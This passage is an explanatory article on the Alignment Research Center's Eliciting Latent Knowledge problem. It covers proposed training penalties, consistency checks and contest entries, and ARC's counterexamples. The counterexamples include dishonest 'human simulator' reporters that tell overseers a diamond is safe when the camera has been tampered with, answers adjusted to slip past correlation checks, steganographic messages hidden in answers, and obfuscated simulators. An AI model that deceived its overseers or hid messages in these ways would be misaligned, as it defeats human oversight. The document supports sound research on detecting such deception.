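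A large predictor is a problem here too, because the translator may have to process a great many nodes. But the translator has an advantage over the simulator in speed, though not in length. The predictor has already done the heavy computation needed to find an explanation, and the translator can reuse it. The simulator has only the video and the actions, so it must find an explanation itself. If a larger predictor also does more inference, the translator has more work to reuse.

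How much this advantage is worth depends on the training questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the predictor has 10^13 nodes. The translator reads one node in a million for each question and spends ten steps on each, so an answer takes

10^13 × 10^−6 × 10 = 10^8 steps

The simulator needs 10^6 steps to compare one possible explanation with the video, so comparing k explanations takes 10^6 × k steps, whatever the size of the predictor. The simulator and the translator take the same number of steps when k = 100, so the simulator is faster only if a typical question requires fewer than 100 explanations.

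We can also fix k and vary the predictor's size. With n nodes, the translator takes n/10^5 steps, so the two reporters take the same number of steps when n = 10^11 × k. If 20 explanations are enough, that happens at 2 × 10^12 nodes, and the predictor with 10^13 nodes is five times too large for the translator to take fewer steps.

The counterexample arises when inference in the human model stays easy on the training set. Then k stays small, and with a large enough predictor the simulator is faster than the honest reporter.

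Inference can't always be easy. If the footage shows an encrypted message, working out the original text could take longer than anyone can wait. This gives the translator no advantage over the simulator, because the predictor hasn't decrypted the message either. The simulator can leave impossible questions unanswered and still do no worse than the translator.

Penalizing only running time would also work poorly, because the fastest reporter may be a table of memorized training answers, which is useless on new questions. A time penalty can reward subtler shortcuts too. For example, if balls in the training videos only hit their close neighbors, a program that checks only for those collisions runs faster but fails once the balls mix. Adding a penalty on program length would discourage the table, but it would also count against a long translator. Developers would then have to choose how many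 extra steps of computation to accept for each bit saved in program length.

Counting logic gates, the basic components of a digital circuit, avoids having to choose how to weigh storage against processing, because both take gates. But nobody has shown that the resulting weighting favors the translator.

### Dependence on late variables

A predictor that works through events in order computes the predicted video last. A reporter that relies on the video is suspicious because the facts about the diamond were available earlier. The third penalty therefore counts all the computation needed to produce the activations that the reporter reads.

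The measure used to choose a reporter must also count the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs, which are available from the start, and recompute everything else itself.

ARC's pseudocode covers both costs with a single penalty on the reporter's running time. It assumes that the predictor generates its latent variables one after another, each from the earlier ones and some random noise. The reporter receives the noise, the earlier footage and the actions, but not the finished variables. To get a particular variable, it has to recompute the ones that lead up to it, so later variables take longer.

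Suppose the predictor works through 60 seconds of events, using one unit of computation per second. At second 10, a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake picture in front of the camera. At second 50, the picture rips. The translator can answer "no" after 10 units. The simulator's answer depends on whether a person watching the video would notice anything, so it has to continue for at least 50 units.

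The counterexample is a reporter that stops as soon as it can. Each further variable in a huge predictor takes a lot of computation, so it can be worth putting some effort into finding an argument that settles the answer early. An honest reporter would stop once it had an argument that the diamond will be safe. A dishonest one can stop once it has an argument that *either* the diamond will be safe *or* people will believe it is. That condition is easier to meet, so the dishonest reporter never has to run longer than the honest one and sometimes stops sooner.

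Suppose a skilled robber tampers with the camera at second 5, so that it will show the diamond in place whatever happens. The robber will take the diamond at second 20, but only if nobody can detect the theft. At second 5, it is already settled that nobody watching will think the diamond has been stolen, but not whether it will be. The dishonest reporter stops at second 5 and says that the diamond is safe, while the honest one continues to second 20 and reports the theft.

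Training can reward the dishonest reporter even when every label is correct. Suppose that at second 5 a guard switches the camera to a recording for maintenance, and the diamond stays where it is. People see a diamond and correctly answer "yes". The honest reporter has to follow events to the end to be sure, which takes 60 units of computation, while the dishonest one gives the same answer using only 5.

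Letting the reporter choose a small set of activations to read doesn't avoid this. *ELK prize results* (2022), the Alignment Research Center's review of proposals entered in a contest, points out that it may take fewer activations to determine what people will believe than to determine what is true.

### Compatibility with many predictors

A translator depends on how one particular predictor represents the world. For example, it might check whether node 38 equals node 187, which gives information about the diamond only if those nodes have the meanings the translator relies on. If someone rearranged the predictor's internals, the translator's answers would become meaningless, but the simulator would keep working as long as the new predictor represented the video in the same way.

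The fourth penalty uses this difference. It is the reporter's length plus the logarithm of the number of predictors with which the reporter gives plausible answers. Mark Xu, one of ARC's researchers, explained the logarithm with the example of a predictor that takes 1,000 bits to describe. If a reporter is compatible with only eight predictors, including this one, then three bits are enough to identify it, so knowing the reporter saves 997 bits.

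The penalty therefore measures the length of a single description of the reporter and the predictor together. A long translator can offset its own length by shortening the rest of the description, because its definitions also contain information about the predictor. The two parts of the penalty must have equal weight, since both count bits of the same description.

The following example uses Xu's predictor and invented lengths for the reporters.

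| Reporter | Its own length (bits) | Bits to identify the predictor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 600 | 3 | 603 |
| Human simulator | 400 | 900 | 1,300 |
| Simulator that memorizes the predictor | 1,400 | 0 | 1,400 |

A penalty on length alone would favor the simulator, but the combined penalty favors the translator. The last row is ARC's counterexample, a reporter that has memorized the predictor. Before each answer, it checks a few random details of the predictor it is attached to. If they match what it memorized, it simulates a human. Otherwise it answers nonsense, so it is compatible with only one predictor.

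In the table, this trick fails because memorizing the predictor takes 1,000 bits. But if the translator needs 5,000 bits and the predictor still needs 1,000, the translator's total is 5,003, which is higher than either simulator's. In general, the translator has the lowest total only if it is shorter than the simulator and the predictor combined. With a predictor like the one in the Game of Life, which has few rules but a vast number of cells, the translator may be far longer than both.

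A good predictor may never be that simple, because it has to predict people and so must contain a lot of psychology. But the simulator also describes how people answer questions, so it helps to identify this psychology about as well as the translator does. The translator has an advantage only in identifying the rest of the predictor.

### Estimating the number of compatible predictors

Nobody can count every compatible predictor, so ARC's pseudocode estimates the number by searching for a simpler compatible predictor. It starts from the real predictor and uses gradient descent to reduce the sum of the parameters' size and the implausibility of the reporter's answers. If the search finds a much simpler predictor that still works with the reporter, the reporter evidently carries little information about the real one. The penalty is the amount by which the search reduces the sum, plus the reporter's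 size.

This search needs a demanding test of plausibility. If people only judge single answers about videos that the alternative predictor has made up, the simplest alternative is one that makes up videos in which nothing interesting ever happens, and the answers about them would all look reasonable. ARC therefore wants the test to include conditional probabilities, such as how likely the diamond is to disappear once a thief has entered. The search would run alongside the main training to save computation, but it has to keep up with that training. Otherwise a reporter could lower its penalty by making simpler predictors hard to find.

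The estimate also creates an easier way to cheat. A simulator could store only the size of the real predictor and answer nonsense whenever it is attached to a smaller predictor. The search then finds nothing simpler, so the estimated penalty is little more than the length of the simulator. A true count would avoid this problem, because there are 2^1,000 strings of 1,000 bits, and knowing that the predictor is one of them doesn't reduce the number of bits needed to specify it. A later variant, the circuit distillation prior, fixes this by measuring how many more gates it takes to specify the real predictor once we know that the reporter works with it. The translator still scores worse than the simulator under this variant if the predictor is small enough compared with the translator.

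Two contest entries strengthened the penalty by also penalizing a reporter if a small change would make it compatible with many predictors. This penalizes a simulator that checks its predictor, because removing the check turns it into an ordinary simulator. The Alignment Research Center responded with a scrambled version of that reporter, which mixes the check and the simulation so thoroughly that separating them would be harder than training a new simulator from scratch. If simulation takes few enough bits and steps to begin with, the scrambled version can still take fewer bits and steps than translation.

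### An earlier way for honesty to pay for itself

The fourth penalty developed from a proposal in Christiano's *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. The proposal concerns a model that already has to predict people in order to predict the world. Suppose this world model takes a trillion bits to describe. A component that reads off the predicted human answer takes 1,000 more bits, and an honest one takes 10,000 more, because it has to specify what words mean.

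Christiano's idea was to include both components. The first stage specifies both of them and half of the world model, for N/2 + 11,000 bits. The second stage fills in the other half, including the people, but only in ways that make the two components agree on the training questions. If only one in 2^10,000 possible humans would use words as the honest component does, this condition saves 10,000 bits. The total is

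(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000

This is as short as the dishonest model, so the method can remove the simulator's advantage. But it doesn't favor honesty by itself, and Christiano needed further steps to make it do so.

*Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, which grew out of work with Christiano, describes many ways to attack the proposal. The condition is powerful, and a dishonest model can use it for other purposes. For example, it can require the second half of the world model to predict one part of the training data from another, and so get much of the world model without having to specify it directly.

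One repair is to require agreement on all possible questions instead of only those in the training data. This requires an exception for questions that people couldn't understand, since the honest answer and the human answer should differ there. But a human model with "rocks for brains" understands nothing, so the exception covers every question and the model always passes. If such a model takes 50 bits to describe, at least one in 2^50 random human models passes. The condition therefore saves at most 50 bits, but the honest component requires a saving of 10,000.

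### Questions that are hard only for a simulator

ARC considers running time the most promising of the four penalties. The counterexample to it depends on the training questions, which developers can choose. To favor the translator, a question must have an answer that the predictor has already computed to make its forecast, that the human labeler knows, and that takes a lot of computation to find from the footage.

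A combination lock could provide such a question. Suppose a locksmith sets a six-digit lock in secret, and the lock clicks once for each correct digit. The footage shows enough failed attempts to determine the combination, and the predictor has to work it out to forecast well whether the next attempt will open the door. A translator can then look up the combination, while a simulator has to search through up to a million possibilities or find a clever way to rule most of them out. The locksmith knows the answer and can label the example.

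The table extends the earlier calculation to a mixture of easy questions, which require 20 explanations, and hard ones, which require 1,000. It lists computation in millions of steps. The mixed reporter simulates a human on easy questions and translates on hard ones. We assume for now that distinguishing the two takes no computation.

| Questions | Direct translator | Human simulator | Mixed reporter |
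|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Hard | 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Average if 5% are hard | 100 | 69 | 24 |
| Average if 10% are hard | 100 | 118 | 28 |

The translator becomes faster than the simulator once about 8.2% of the questions are hard, but the mixed reporter is faster than both. When 10% of the questions are hard, the mixed reporter could use up to 72 million steps per question to decide which method to use and still be faster than the translator.

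The mixed reporter is also dangerous. If a flawless video loop hides a theft, the footage looks ordinary, so whether the diamond is safe seems like an easy question. The reporter would simulate a human and say that the diamond is safe.

Christiano and colleagues anticipated this difficulty, noting that translation has to take less time than every other change to the simulator, not just less than the plain simulator. In the example, developers would have to make almost all the questions hard, or make the easy ones so difficult to recognize that sorting them wasn't worthwhile. A length penalty would also help by counting against the mixed reporter, which contains two programs, but it would help the plain simulator even more.

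Christiano and colleagues have no general recipe for such questions and would rely on skilled people to invent them. But they can't rule out that translation is the fastest method on some dataset, and they are less hopeful about the other three penalties.

If they had to use these ideas on a real system, they would train many reporters with different combinations of penalties and treat a plan as suspect if any of them reported tampering. Then only one reporter has to notice a given problem. This works only if no reporter was given a reason to raise false alarms, so developers couldn't reward reporters simply for disagreeing.

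### Extracting the translator from a dishonest reporter

The mixed reporter gives false answers, but it contains a translator. This may be enough, because Christiano and colleagues think the hardest part of the problem is finding any task for which direct translation is the best solution. If the reporter that needs the least computation uses translation as one of its parts, it may be possible to extract that part and use it alone.

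This would be fairly simple if we knew the other parts of the reporter. Suppose we know that the best reporter simulates a human on easy questions and calls some unknown program g on hard ones. We can fix the first part and search only for g. If 10% of questions are hard, the reporter takes 28 million steps on average when g is a translator and 118 million when g is a simulator, so the penalty now clearly favors the translator. After training, we discard the rule about easy questions and use g for every question.

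The same approach could deal with the reporter that stops once people are sure to believe the diamond is safe. That reporter still has to detect when the diamond really is safe, because that is one of its two conditions for stopping. If we knew about the other condition, we could remove it.

In general, we don't know which shortcuts work best, since that depends on the predictor, the data and the human model. ARC suggests finding them with imitative generalization, which searches for knowledge that a person with AI assistants can use. The person would try to get the best possible score in the training game, including the penalty, and the search would find whatever knowledge helped most, which might be a translator together with several shortcuts. Developers would then ask the same person to use the same knowledge to answer truthfully, without trying to get a good score.

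This would avoid the problem with an ordinary trained reporter, which uses shortcuts whenever they lower the training loss and can't be instructed not to. But it requires imitative generalization to be at least as good as gradient descent at finding tricks for the game. Human judgment might guide the search well, or putting the tricks into a form people can use might take much more computation. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* calls the method "more of a research proposal than an algorithm" because many questions about it are open.

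The reporter with the lowest total penalty also might not contain a translator. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough for a typical bad reporter to rely on one. They were most optimistic about combining the penalties on running time and late variables with checks that the reporter's answers to different inputs are consistent.

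Even then, the translator might be incomplete. In the example, the search tests g only on hard questions. If these questions are all about locks, g has to translate combinations but not the location of a diamond, and it could be useless or dishonest about everything else. The hard training questions would therefore have to involve the same concepts as the questions that matter after training, including whether someone has tampered with the camera.

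## Checking the reporter's answers against one another

A human simulator tries to give a convincing answer about each input and ignores its answers about the others. Developers could run the predictor on many inputs, ask the reporter about all of them, and penalize inconsistent answers. Contrast-consistent search, a method for language models, uses one of the simplest consistency checks, that the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. ARC wanted checks that compare answers about different situations. A direct translator should pass many of these without extra computation because it reads all its answers from the same predictor, while a simulator might need a lot of computation to keep its answers consistent.

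### Cases that are almost the same

Suppose a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera twice, and the only difference is that the picture's edge is visible in one of the videos. The human simulator reports tampering in that video and an undisturbed diamond in the other. The direct translator reports tampering in both. Someone who compared the simulator's answers might question them, because shifting the picture a few millimetres shouldn't change whether there was a theft.

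Christiano hoped to turn this into a rule for finding the correspondence c. In *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, he suggested requiring something like

c(f′(t, s′)) = f(t, c(s′))

Here t is a small change described in words, such as "the camera turns slightly to the left". The function f′ makes this change in one of the predictor's histories, s′, and f makes it in a human history. Changing a predictor history and then translating it should give the same result as translating it first and then making the change.

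Christiano couldn't make this work because nobody knows how to find f′. The predictor's variables aren't labeled to show which change corresponds to turning the camera, and learning that change from its effect on the video lets the simulator work from the observations again. One could instead assume that changing a few bits of the predictor's history is always a small change, but he thought such assumptions would be very brittle.

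A rule like this may also have useless solutions. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* considers requiring a translated state to develop, under the human's rules, into the translation of the predictor's next state. A translation that turns every state into an empty grid meets this requirement, since an empty grid stays empty. If training penalizes uncertain forecasts, the translation could also describe the whole world as a computer inside the human's model that calculates what comes next. Consistency checks therefore have to accompany ordinary training on questions and test something a simulator gets wrong.

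### Explanations that avoid each other

ARC's worked example tests how often the reporter says that two events happened together. A robber will steal the diamond unless the SmartVault stops them. The vault sometimes stops the robber and sometimes tampers with the sensors so that nothing appears to have happened. The diamond looks safe if the vault does either or both.

Some plans have a feature X, such as reading the same memory location repeatedly. The predictor has learned that this can corrupt the camera's memory, so given X it assigns a 49% chance to tampering and a 1% chance to a real defense. People can notice X but don't know why it matters, and their model assigns 1% to each. We assume both models treat the two events as independent.

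The direct translator reports the predictor's probabilities. It gives a 0.49 × 0.01 = 0.49% chance that both events happen, so the chance that the diamond looks safe is

0.49 + 0.01 − 0.0049 = 49.51%

The human simulator takes its videos from the predictor, so the diamond looks safe equally often. But it explains those videos with the human's model, in which the chance of a safe-looking diamond is only 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0001 = 1.99%. Given that the diamond looks safe, the human's model implies

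P(tampering) = 0.01/0.0199 ≈ 50.3%

P(both) = 0.0001/0.0199 ≈ 0.50%

The probability of a real defense is also 50.3%. Multiplying by 49.51% gives the simulator's overall figures of 24.9% for tampering, 24.9% for a defense and 0.25% for both. (ARC's text gives 0.5% for both, which matches the figure before this multiplication.) The table shows the answers each reporter would give over 10,000 runs with feature X.

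| Reported event | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 4,900 | 2,488 |
| Real defense | 100 | 2,488 |
| Both | 49 | 25 |
| Both, if the events were independent | 49 | 619 |

The first two rows alone wouldn't expose the simulator. People who don't understand X learn only that it makes the diamond look safe, which it could do by helping the defense. But it is suspicious that the simulator's two events almost never coincide. This happens because, in the human's model, once one event explains the picture, the other is unnecessary.

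This is a sensible way to reason about a single video. In the human's own model, it doesn't produce an overall correlation either, because safe-looking videos are rare enough there. The correlation appears because the predictor generates those videos about 25 times as often as the human's model expects. Let p be the probability that the human's model gives each event, s = 2p − p² its probability that the diamond looks safe, and q the predictor's probability for the same thing. For the simulator,

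P(both) − P(tampering) × P(defense) = (q × p²/s) × (1 − q/s)

This is negative when q is greater than s, positive when q is smaller, and zero when they are equal. Developers can therefore estimate q by running the predictor on many inputs with feature X, work out which sign a simulator would produce, and penalize correlations with that sign.

An honest reporter might also show such a correlation, for instance if the vault has the resources for only one of the two actions. ARC maintains that the simulator's correlation would still be more negative. This is true with the probabilities above, which give about −0.10 for the honest reporter and −0.32 for the simulator. But if X raised the chance of each action to 25% and the vault could never do both, the honest reporter's correlation would be −0.33. A simulator whose human model still treated the actions as independent would again have −0.32,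 so the check would penalize the honest reporter slightly more than the simulator.

### Provers in separate rooms

Complexity theory gives a reason to think that a consistent lie could take a lot of computation. In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing time questions a prover who has unlimited computing power but may be lying. *Verifier Non-Locality in Interactive Proofs* (2018) recounts that a verifier with one prover can settle exactly the problems in the class PSPACE, which a computer can solve with memory that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. With several provers who can't communicate, the class becomes NEXP, which includes every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Theorists believe NEXP is much larger than PSPACE.

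The extra power comes from comparing answers. Suppose two provers claim they can color a map with three colors so that neighboring countries differ. The verifier asks one prover for the color of France and the other for the color of Germany, and the answers have to differ. Sometimes the verifier asks both about France, and the answers have to match. A single prover who heard both questions could always give a suitable pair of colors, even if the map had no valid coloring. Provers in separate rooms need a plan that covers every pair of questions, and if no valid coloring exists, every plan fails on at least one pair.

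A reporter that answers about each input separately is in a similar position. Christiano and colleagues point out that if developers choose sets of inputs at random, a dishonest reporter doesn't know which of exponentially many possible sets of other inputs its answer has to fit. Honest answers might then be the easiest way to pass. A verifier can also check much more by questioning two cooperating provers separately than by listening to two debaters who can hear each other.

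The comparison is limited because the theorem about provers relies on tests that false claims are likely to fail, however clever the provers are, and nobody has such tests for the location of a diamond. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some false story is always consistent, because people seem to need a preference for simple explanations, as well as consistency, to work out what is true. If they are right, the checks can help only by making the false story harder to compute than the true one.

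### A dishonest reporter that passes the check

Christiano and colleagues sketch a reporter that could pass their correlation check. It starts with the human simulator's answers, then looks for a feature X of the current input and two properties, Y and Z, that a simulator would make suspiciously correlated. It works out the sign of that correlation and shifts its answers about Y and Z the other way, leaving its account of the video unchanged. It repeats this for other properties until the penalties it avoids outweigh what it loses by departing from the most believable answers.

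In the tampering example, the reporter would report more often that both events had happened. If it does so in 17% of the cases where the diamond looks safe, instead of 0.5%, its overall figures become 28.9% for tampering, 28.9% for a real defense and 8.4% for both. Since 0.289 × 0.289 ≈ 0.084, the suspicious correlation disappears. The reporter now reports that the vault defended the diamond in about 2,890 of 10,000 runs, when it did so in 100. By adjusting its answers further, it could look more consistent than an honest reporter, which can't change the correlations it reports. Christiano and colleagues didn't know whether this problem was fatal.

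Most of this work depends only on the human's model, so it takes no longer when the predictor is larger. The exception is working out the sign of the correlation, which depends on how often the diamond looks safe given X. The obvious method is to run the predictor on several inputs with that feature, but with a huge predictor this might take more computation than answering honestly.

The dishonest reporter could avoid these runs by using a model of intermediate size. Suppose the human's model has size N, the intermediate model has size 2N, and the predictor has size 10^12 × N. The intermediate model is somewhat better than the human's, so where the two disagree, the human's model is probably wrong. The intermediate model only has to represent that plans with feature X often lead to reassuring footage, not the physics of memory corruption.

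Suppose running a model takes one step per node. A thousand runs of the intermediate model then take 2,000N steps. A direct translator that reads only one in a million of the predictor's nodes still takes at least 1,000,000N steps, 500 times as many.

This is still only a sketch, since nobody has written out the checks and the dishonest reporter in full and shown that that reporter would get a low loss. Changing the answers about Y to fix their correlation with Z also changes their correlation with everything else, so the corrections might multiply until they take more computation than translation. There may also be human errors that no model much smaller than the predictor can detect.

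Christiano and colleagues think it quite possible that some consistency check gives direct translation a large computational advantage, but they haven't found one or proved that one exists. An honest reporter may also fail some checks, because people are sometimes systematically wrong about which events go together.

In his comments on *answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*, Christiano describes the most general form of cheating, in which the reporter gives whatever probabilities have the highest expected score from the human judge. By definition, no other reporter can have a higher expected score. Requiring certain answers to be independent might rule out the plain human simulator, but it wouldn't rule out this reporter. He thought this reporter would be about as simple to describe as the plain simulator, though it might need somewhat more computation.

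### Two answers that have to agree

Requiring consistency can also reduce the number of bits needed to describe honest answers. Christiano's 2021 proposal chooses the model of the human so that an honest answering function and one that predicts human answers agree. The bits this saves in describing the human are meant to offset the bits needed to describe the honest function.

Without that condition, an honest model contains two descriptions of language, one in the honest function and one in its model of how people use words. A dishonest model contains only a description of people, from which it derives both their language and their mistakes. Christiano wanted to specify the language and infer much of the model of people from it.

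The condition can't save more bits than the honest function takes, because the model can always produce agreement in an easier way, by changing one function into a copy of the other. The condition can therefore only produce a tie, and Christiano proposed breaking it with two kinds of labels: quick answers from a person at the scene, and answers from a slower, more careful process that uses recordings, several witnesses and AI assistants. The two functions have to agree on a small dataset that contains only questions the quick answers get right. The model's main function has to fit a larger dataset, which adds cases where the careful process has corrected a quick answer.

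Christiano's illustration uses 10,000 bits for honesty and 1,000 for predicting the quick answers, as before, and 2,000 for predicting the careful ones. The table shows how many bits each combination needs beyond the world model.

| Main function | Function it has to agree with | Bits for both functions | Saving | Net bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Predicts quick answers | 11,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
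| Honest | Predicts careful answers | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Predicts careful answers | The same function | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Predicts careful answers | Predicts quick answers | At least 2,000 | Small | More than 1,000 if the saving is under 1,000 |

A main function that predicts the quick answers would be shorter but would get the corrected cases wrong. The honest model therefore has the lowest total, as long as agreement between quick and careful answers saves less than 1,000 bits. Christiano expected this agreement to save little, because the careful process usually gives the same answer as the quick one.

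He called these assumptions "somewhat-heroic". One of them is that predicting the careful process takes more bits than predicting the quick one. He hoped that AI assistants would ensure this, since a model can't easily simulate assistants as large as itself. But predicting the quick answers might also require complicated shortcuts, which would reduce the difference.

Ontology mismatch makes the comparison less favorable to the honest model, which then has to specify c as well. The dishonest model has to specify the human's picture of the world, but it can shorten that description with a consistency condition, for instance that the human's and the predictor's models predict roughly the same observations in ordinary situations. Consistency can therefore shorten both descriptions, and nothing guarantees that it shortens the honest model's more.

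### Other uses for the agreement condition

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, examined the proposal with Christiano. His *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* rewrites the second function as a yes-or-no check that the rest of the model has to pass. The honest model uses this check to compare its answers with a human's, but a dishonest model can test some other property and save the bits that property determines, for example by predicting one part of the training data from another.

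A dishonest model could also require its world model to be free of logical contradictions. The honest model can check for both contradictions and agreement with the human, but the two savings may overlap. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ruling out contradictions saves 40,000 bits, agreement alone saves 10,000, and the two together save only 47,000. Relative to the full world model, the dishonest model needs 1,000 − 40,000 = −39,000 bits and the honest one needs 11,000 − 47,000 = −36,000, so the honest one is 3,000 bits longer. Hubinger calls this the composition problem. He suggested applying the conditions in several rounds so that the honest model could also benefit from the rule against contradictions, but he hadn't shown that this would be enough.

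Requiring agreement on all possible inputs was meant to stop the model from exploiting the training data, since recognizing real data among all possible inputs seems to require most of a world model. But digital signatures can make some real data easier to recognize. If the data includes documents signed with a secret key, a short program can recognize them, but nobody without the key can forge new ones. The model could require good predictions only for signed documents. If developers search for violations with an adversary that has seen the training data, it can test the real signed documents but can't produce new ones, so the condition depends on the real data again. Keeping the data from the adversary would fix this, but Hubinger thought it might make the method impossible to implement.

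Training can also change the model of the human to make agreement easier. His example is a person who lives for a million years. Working out what such a person would say might take many bits, and the training data contains no such people. A slightly altered model, in which people never choose to live that long, avoids the question. Christiano's remedy was to hold the honest function fixed while training reduces the disagreement, so that training gains nothing by simplifying the world. Hubinger found a version of this that could be analyzed in bits, but it gave the intended model only a factor of two advantage, so the altered model could still win if avoiding a difficult event saves more bits than that.

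Another difficulty is deciding which parts of the model to specify before applying the condition. The saving depends on specifying the human afterwards, and describing where to divide the model could take many bits. A penalty on squared parameters may help, because it favors spreading a computation over both stages. For example, one parameter of size 1 has a penalty of 1, while two of size ½ have a total penalty of ½. A penalty on absolute sizes would be 1 in both cases, so it wouldn't favor spreading. Hubinger suggested networks in which either part can grow as needed, with a penalty proportional to its size.

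Hubinger considered the version that checks all inputs basically fatally flawed because of the human model with "rocks for brains", which understands no questions. One possible fix is to require agreement on all questions about basic facts, without asking whether the human would understand them. This would work only if a short rule could pick out those questions without referring to the human model. He thought such a rule should be possible but didn't give one.

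### Letting consistency fill in the translation

ARC later proposed using consistency to shorten the reporter. Training would specify only part of the reporter and fill in the rest so that its answers are consistent with one another. It would choose that part based on how well the completed reporter answers questions.

Suppose a predictor represents everything as quarks. A full translator has to specify which arrangements of quarks are diamonds, which might take an enormous number of bits. A shorter description could define a diamond as an arrangement of quarks that is rare, hard and sparkly and occurs in the earth's mantle. If only one kind of arrangement fits, a search can find it, and people can then check the result against other things they know about diamonds.

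This could fix the penalty on reporters that work with many predictors, which fails when the translator is much longer than the predictor. In the earlier example, the predictor took 1,000 bits and the translator took 5,000. The translator's total was 5,003, compared with 1,300 for the human simulator. If a few facts and a rule for completing them took only 600 bits, the translator's total would fall to 603.

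The search would happen during training, so the reporter wouldn't have to repeat it for every question. But it still has to be feasible, and trying every pattern of a million cells in the Game of Life is not. The search would need some sign of progress to guide it.

A consistency check would also need a way to exclude the human simulator. A function that detects whatever people would take for a diamond fits everything they believe about diamonds, so a search for consistent answers may well find that function. ARC hoped to learn a restriction on the search through training that would rule out such functions, but it wasn't clear that one exists. The direct translator and the simulator both give consistent answers, so the answers alone may not show which one produced them. The translator's answers are consistent because the predictor has already worked out how things are related, whereas the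 simulator searches for a story that fits.

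## Testing a reporter by its usefulness, by intervention or in small steps

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center held a contest for new ways to train an honest reporter and received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes and 24 smaller honorable mentions, totaling $274,000.

Under the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a training strategy qualified for a prize if no published counterexample defeated it. To defeat such a strategy, the breaker had to add something new to the story. For two families of proposals, ARC considered the addition an extra pessimistic assumption about the world.

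### Answers that help another AI

A human simulator gives the same answers whenever two predicted videos are identical, so developers could reward a reporter whose answers vary with the predictor's latent state. But a simulator can vary its answers without translating that state, by using it as a source of random numbers. If people who saw the video would put the chance of tampering at 30%, the simulator can report tampering in 30% of such cases.

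Many contestants wanted to reward variation in the reporter's answers only when it was useful. Developers would train another AI, the helper, to perform some task with the reporter's answers, and reward the reporter when the helper did well. In the most common version, the helper guesses the predictor's activations. In others, it forecasts later footage or defends the sensors. The idea is most plausible if the helper has limited computing power. Honest answers contain information about the latent state in a form that is easy to use. Random answers computed from the latent state also contain information about it, but extracting that information could take far more computation than the helper has.

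In *ELK contest submission*, Krakovna, Varma and Kumar used the predictor itself as the helper. It has to forecast the video by querying the reporter. The reporter also trains on human-labeled answers, which should keep it using ordinary language. If a good forecast requires understanding that people lack, a simulator's answers omit that understanding and the forecast gets worse.

These designs are vulnerable to steganography, which means hiding a message in something that looks ordinary. If the reporter can phrase each answer in sixteen ways without changing its meaning, its choice of phrasing carries four bits. A hundred answers then give the helper 400 bits about the predictor's activations, even if a human simulator produced every "yes" and "no".

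The reporter can also hide messages in its answers to questions that people can't check. Suppose there are 100 such questions, and the true answer to each is "yes" nine times out of ten. Honest answers carry about 47 bits in total, because they are fairly predictable, while answers chosen to encode a message can carry 100. ARC believes such channels are essentially always available. It didn't count them as an extra assumption, and it gave only honorable mentions to proposals that they defeat.

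Contestants tried to close these channels by removing differences in wording, asking questions with few possible answers, and requiring the answers to be consistent with one another. Krakovna, Varma and Kumar suggested penalizing long or unpredictable answers, but acknowledged that this doesn't stop steganography in general. The penalty works if hidden messages are less predictable than the truth, but a code could fit in 47 bits and use them for whatever helps the forecast most. Short answers may also make the predictor less competitive, although the three hoped that a high-level summary would often be enough for a good forecast.

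Even a reporter that has to be consistent can send messages through its choice of story. Suppose people who saw the video would consider 2^20 stories equally plausible. The reporter can send the helper 20 bits without contradicting itself by picking one story and answering every question to match it. This is easy if the stories differ in 20 unrelated yes-or-no facts, such as facts about the dark side of the moon. If the facts constrain one another, finding a story that contains the right message could be as hard as solving a large puzzle.

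Developers can avoid questions about the moon, but when tampering is possible, the footage always leaves many relevant facts undetermined. One of these is whether any tampering occurred, so the reporter could use even that answer as part of its code. ARC wasn't sure that a reporter could do this with a feasible amount of computation. It described the claim that a reporter sometimes can as a substantive additional pessimistic assumption, and awarded prizes to the proposals that fail only under this assumption.

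Replacing the helper with a person makes the problem worse. The simulator has already used the whole predicted video to work out what a person would believe, so its answers are ideal for someone who forecasts that video with the human's model, and can be more useful to them than true answers.

### Scrambled simulators

Developers could also do the reverse and penalize a reporter that helps to predict people. A human simulator contains a model of human reasoning, so another network might learn to predict human behavior from its activations. Developers could also measure how much they have to change the reporter before it predicts people well, or compare its structure with that of a known model of people. Each method needs a test other than answering the training questions, such as predicting how people would answer when unsure or how confident they would feel.

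ARC's counterexample is an obfuscated human simulator, one rewritten so that it gives the same outputs but is hard to understand or adapt. The same kind of obfuscation defeated the stricter penalty on reporters compatible with many predictors. The rewritten reporter still answers as a person would, but its internal steps no longer resemble those of an ordinary model of people, so it passes the test.

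The penalty itself pushes training toward such a program, since scrambling lowers it. The scrambled simulator must still be shorter and faster than the translator. In the hard case, the breaker can make the gap between simulation and translation as large as needed, but in a real system the gap might be too small. Gradient descent also might not find a well-scrambled program, even if one had the lowest total loss.

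The strongest form of the counterexample assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This is a way of scrambling programs so that no efficient method can tell which of two programs a scrambled version came from, if the two have the same length and the same outputs. ARC said this is widely considered plausible, and concluded that if it is possible, essentially the only way to adapt the reporter to do anything would be to ask it questions.

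That conclusion goes slightly further than the definition, which implies that a scrambled program hides at least as much as any equally long program with the same outputs. If every such program revealed how to predict people, the scrambled one could reveal it too. Simpler scrambling is enough for ARC's purposes, however, because it defeats each of the concrete tests that contestants proposed. Cryptographic methods can also hide a backdoor in a network from anyone who inspects it.

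### Answers that change smoothly

Sam Marks, listed in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* as winning $20,000, proposed requiring the reporter to be continuous. Suppose a robber raises a screen in front of the camera that shows a film of the untouched room. Raising it takes one second on the first attempt, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. The ninth takes about four milliseconds and the tenth about two, and only the tenth is quick enough to fit between two frames.

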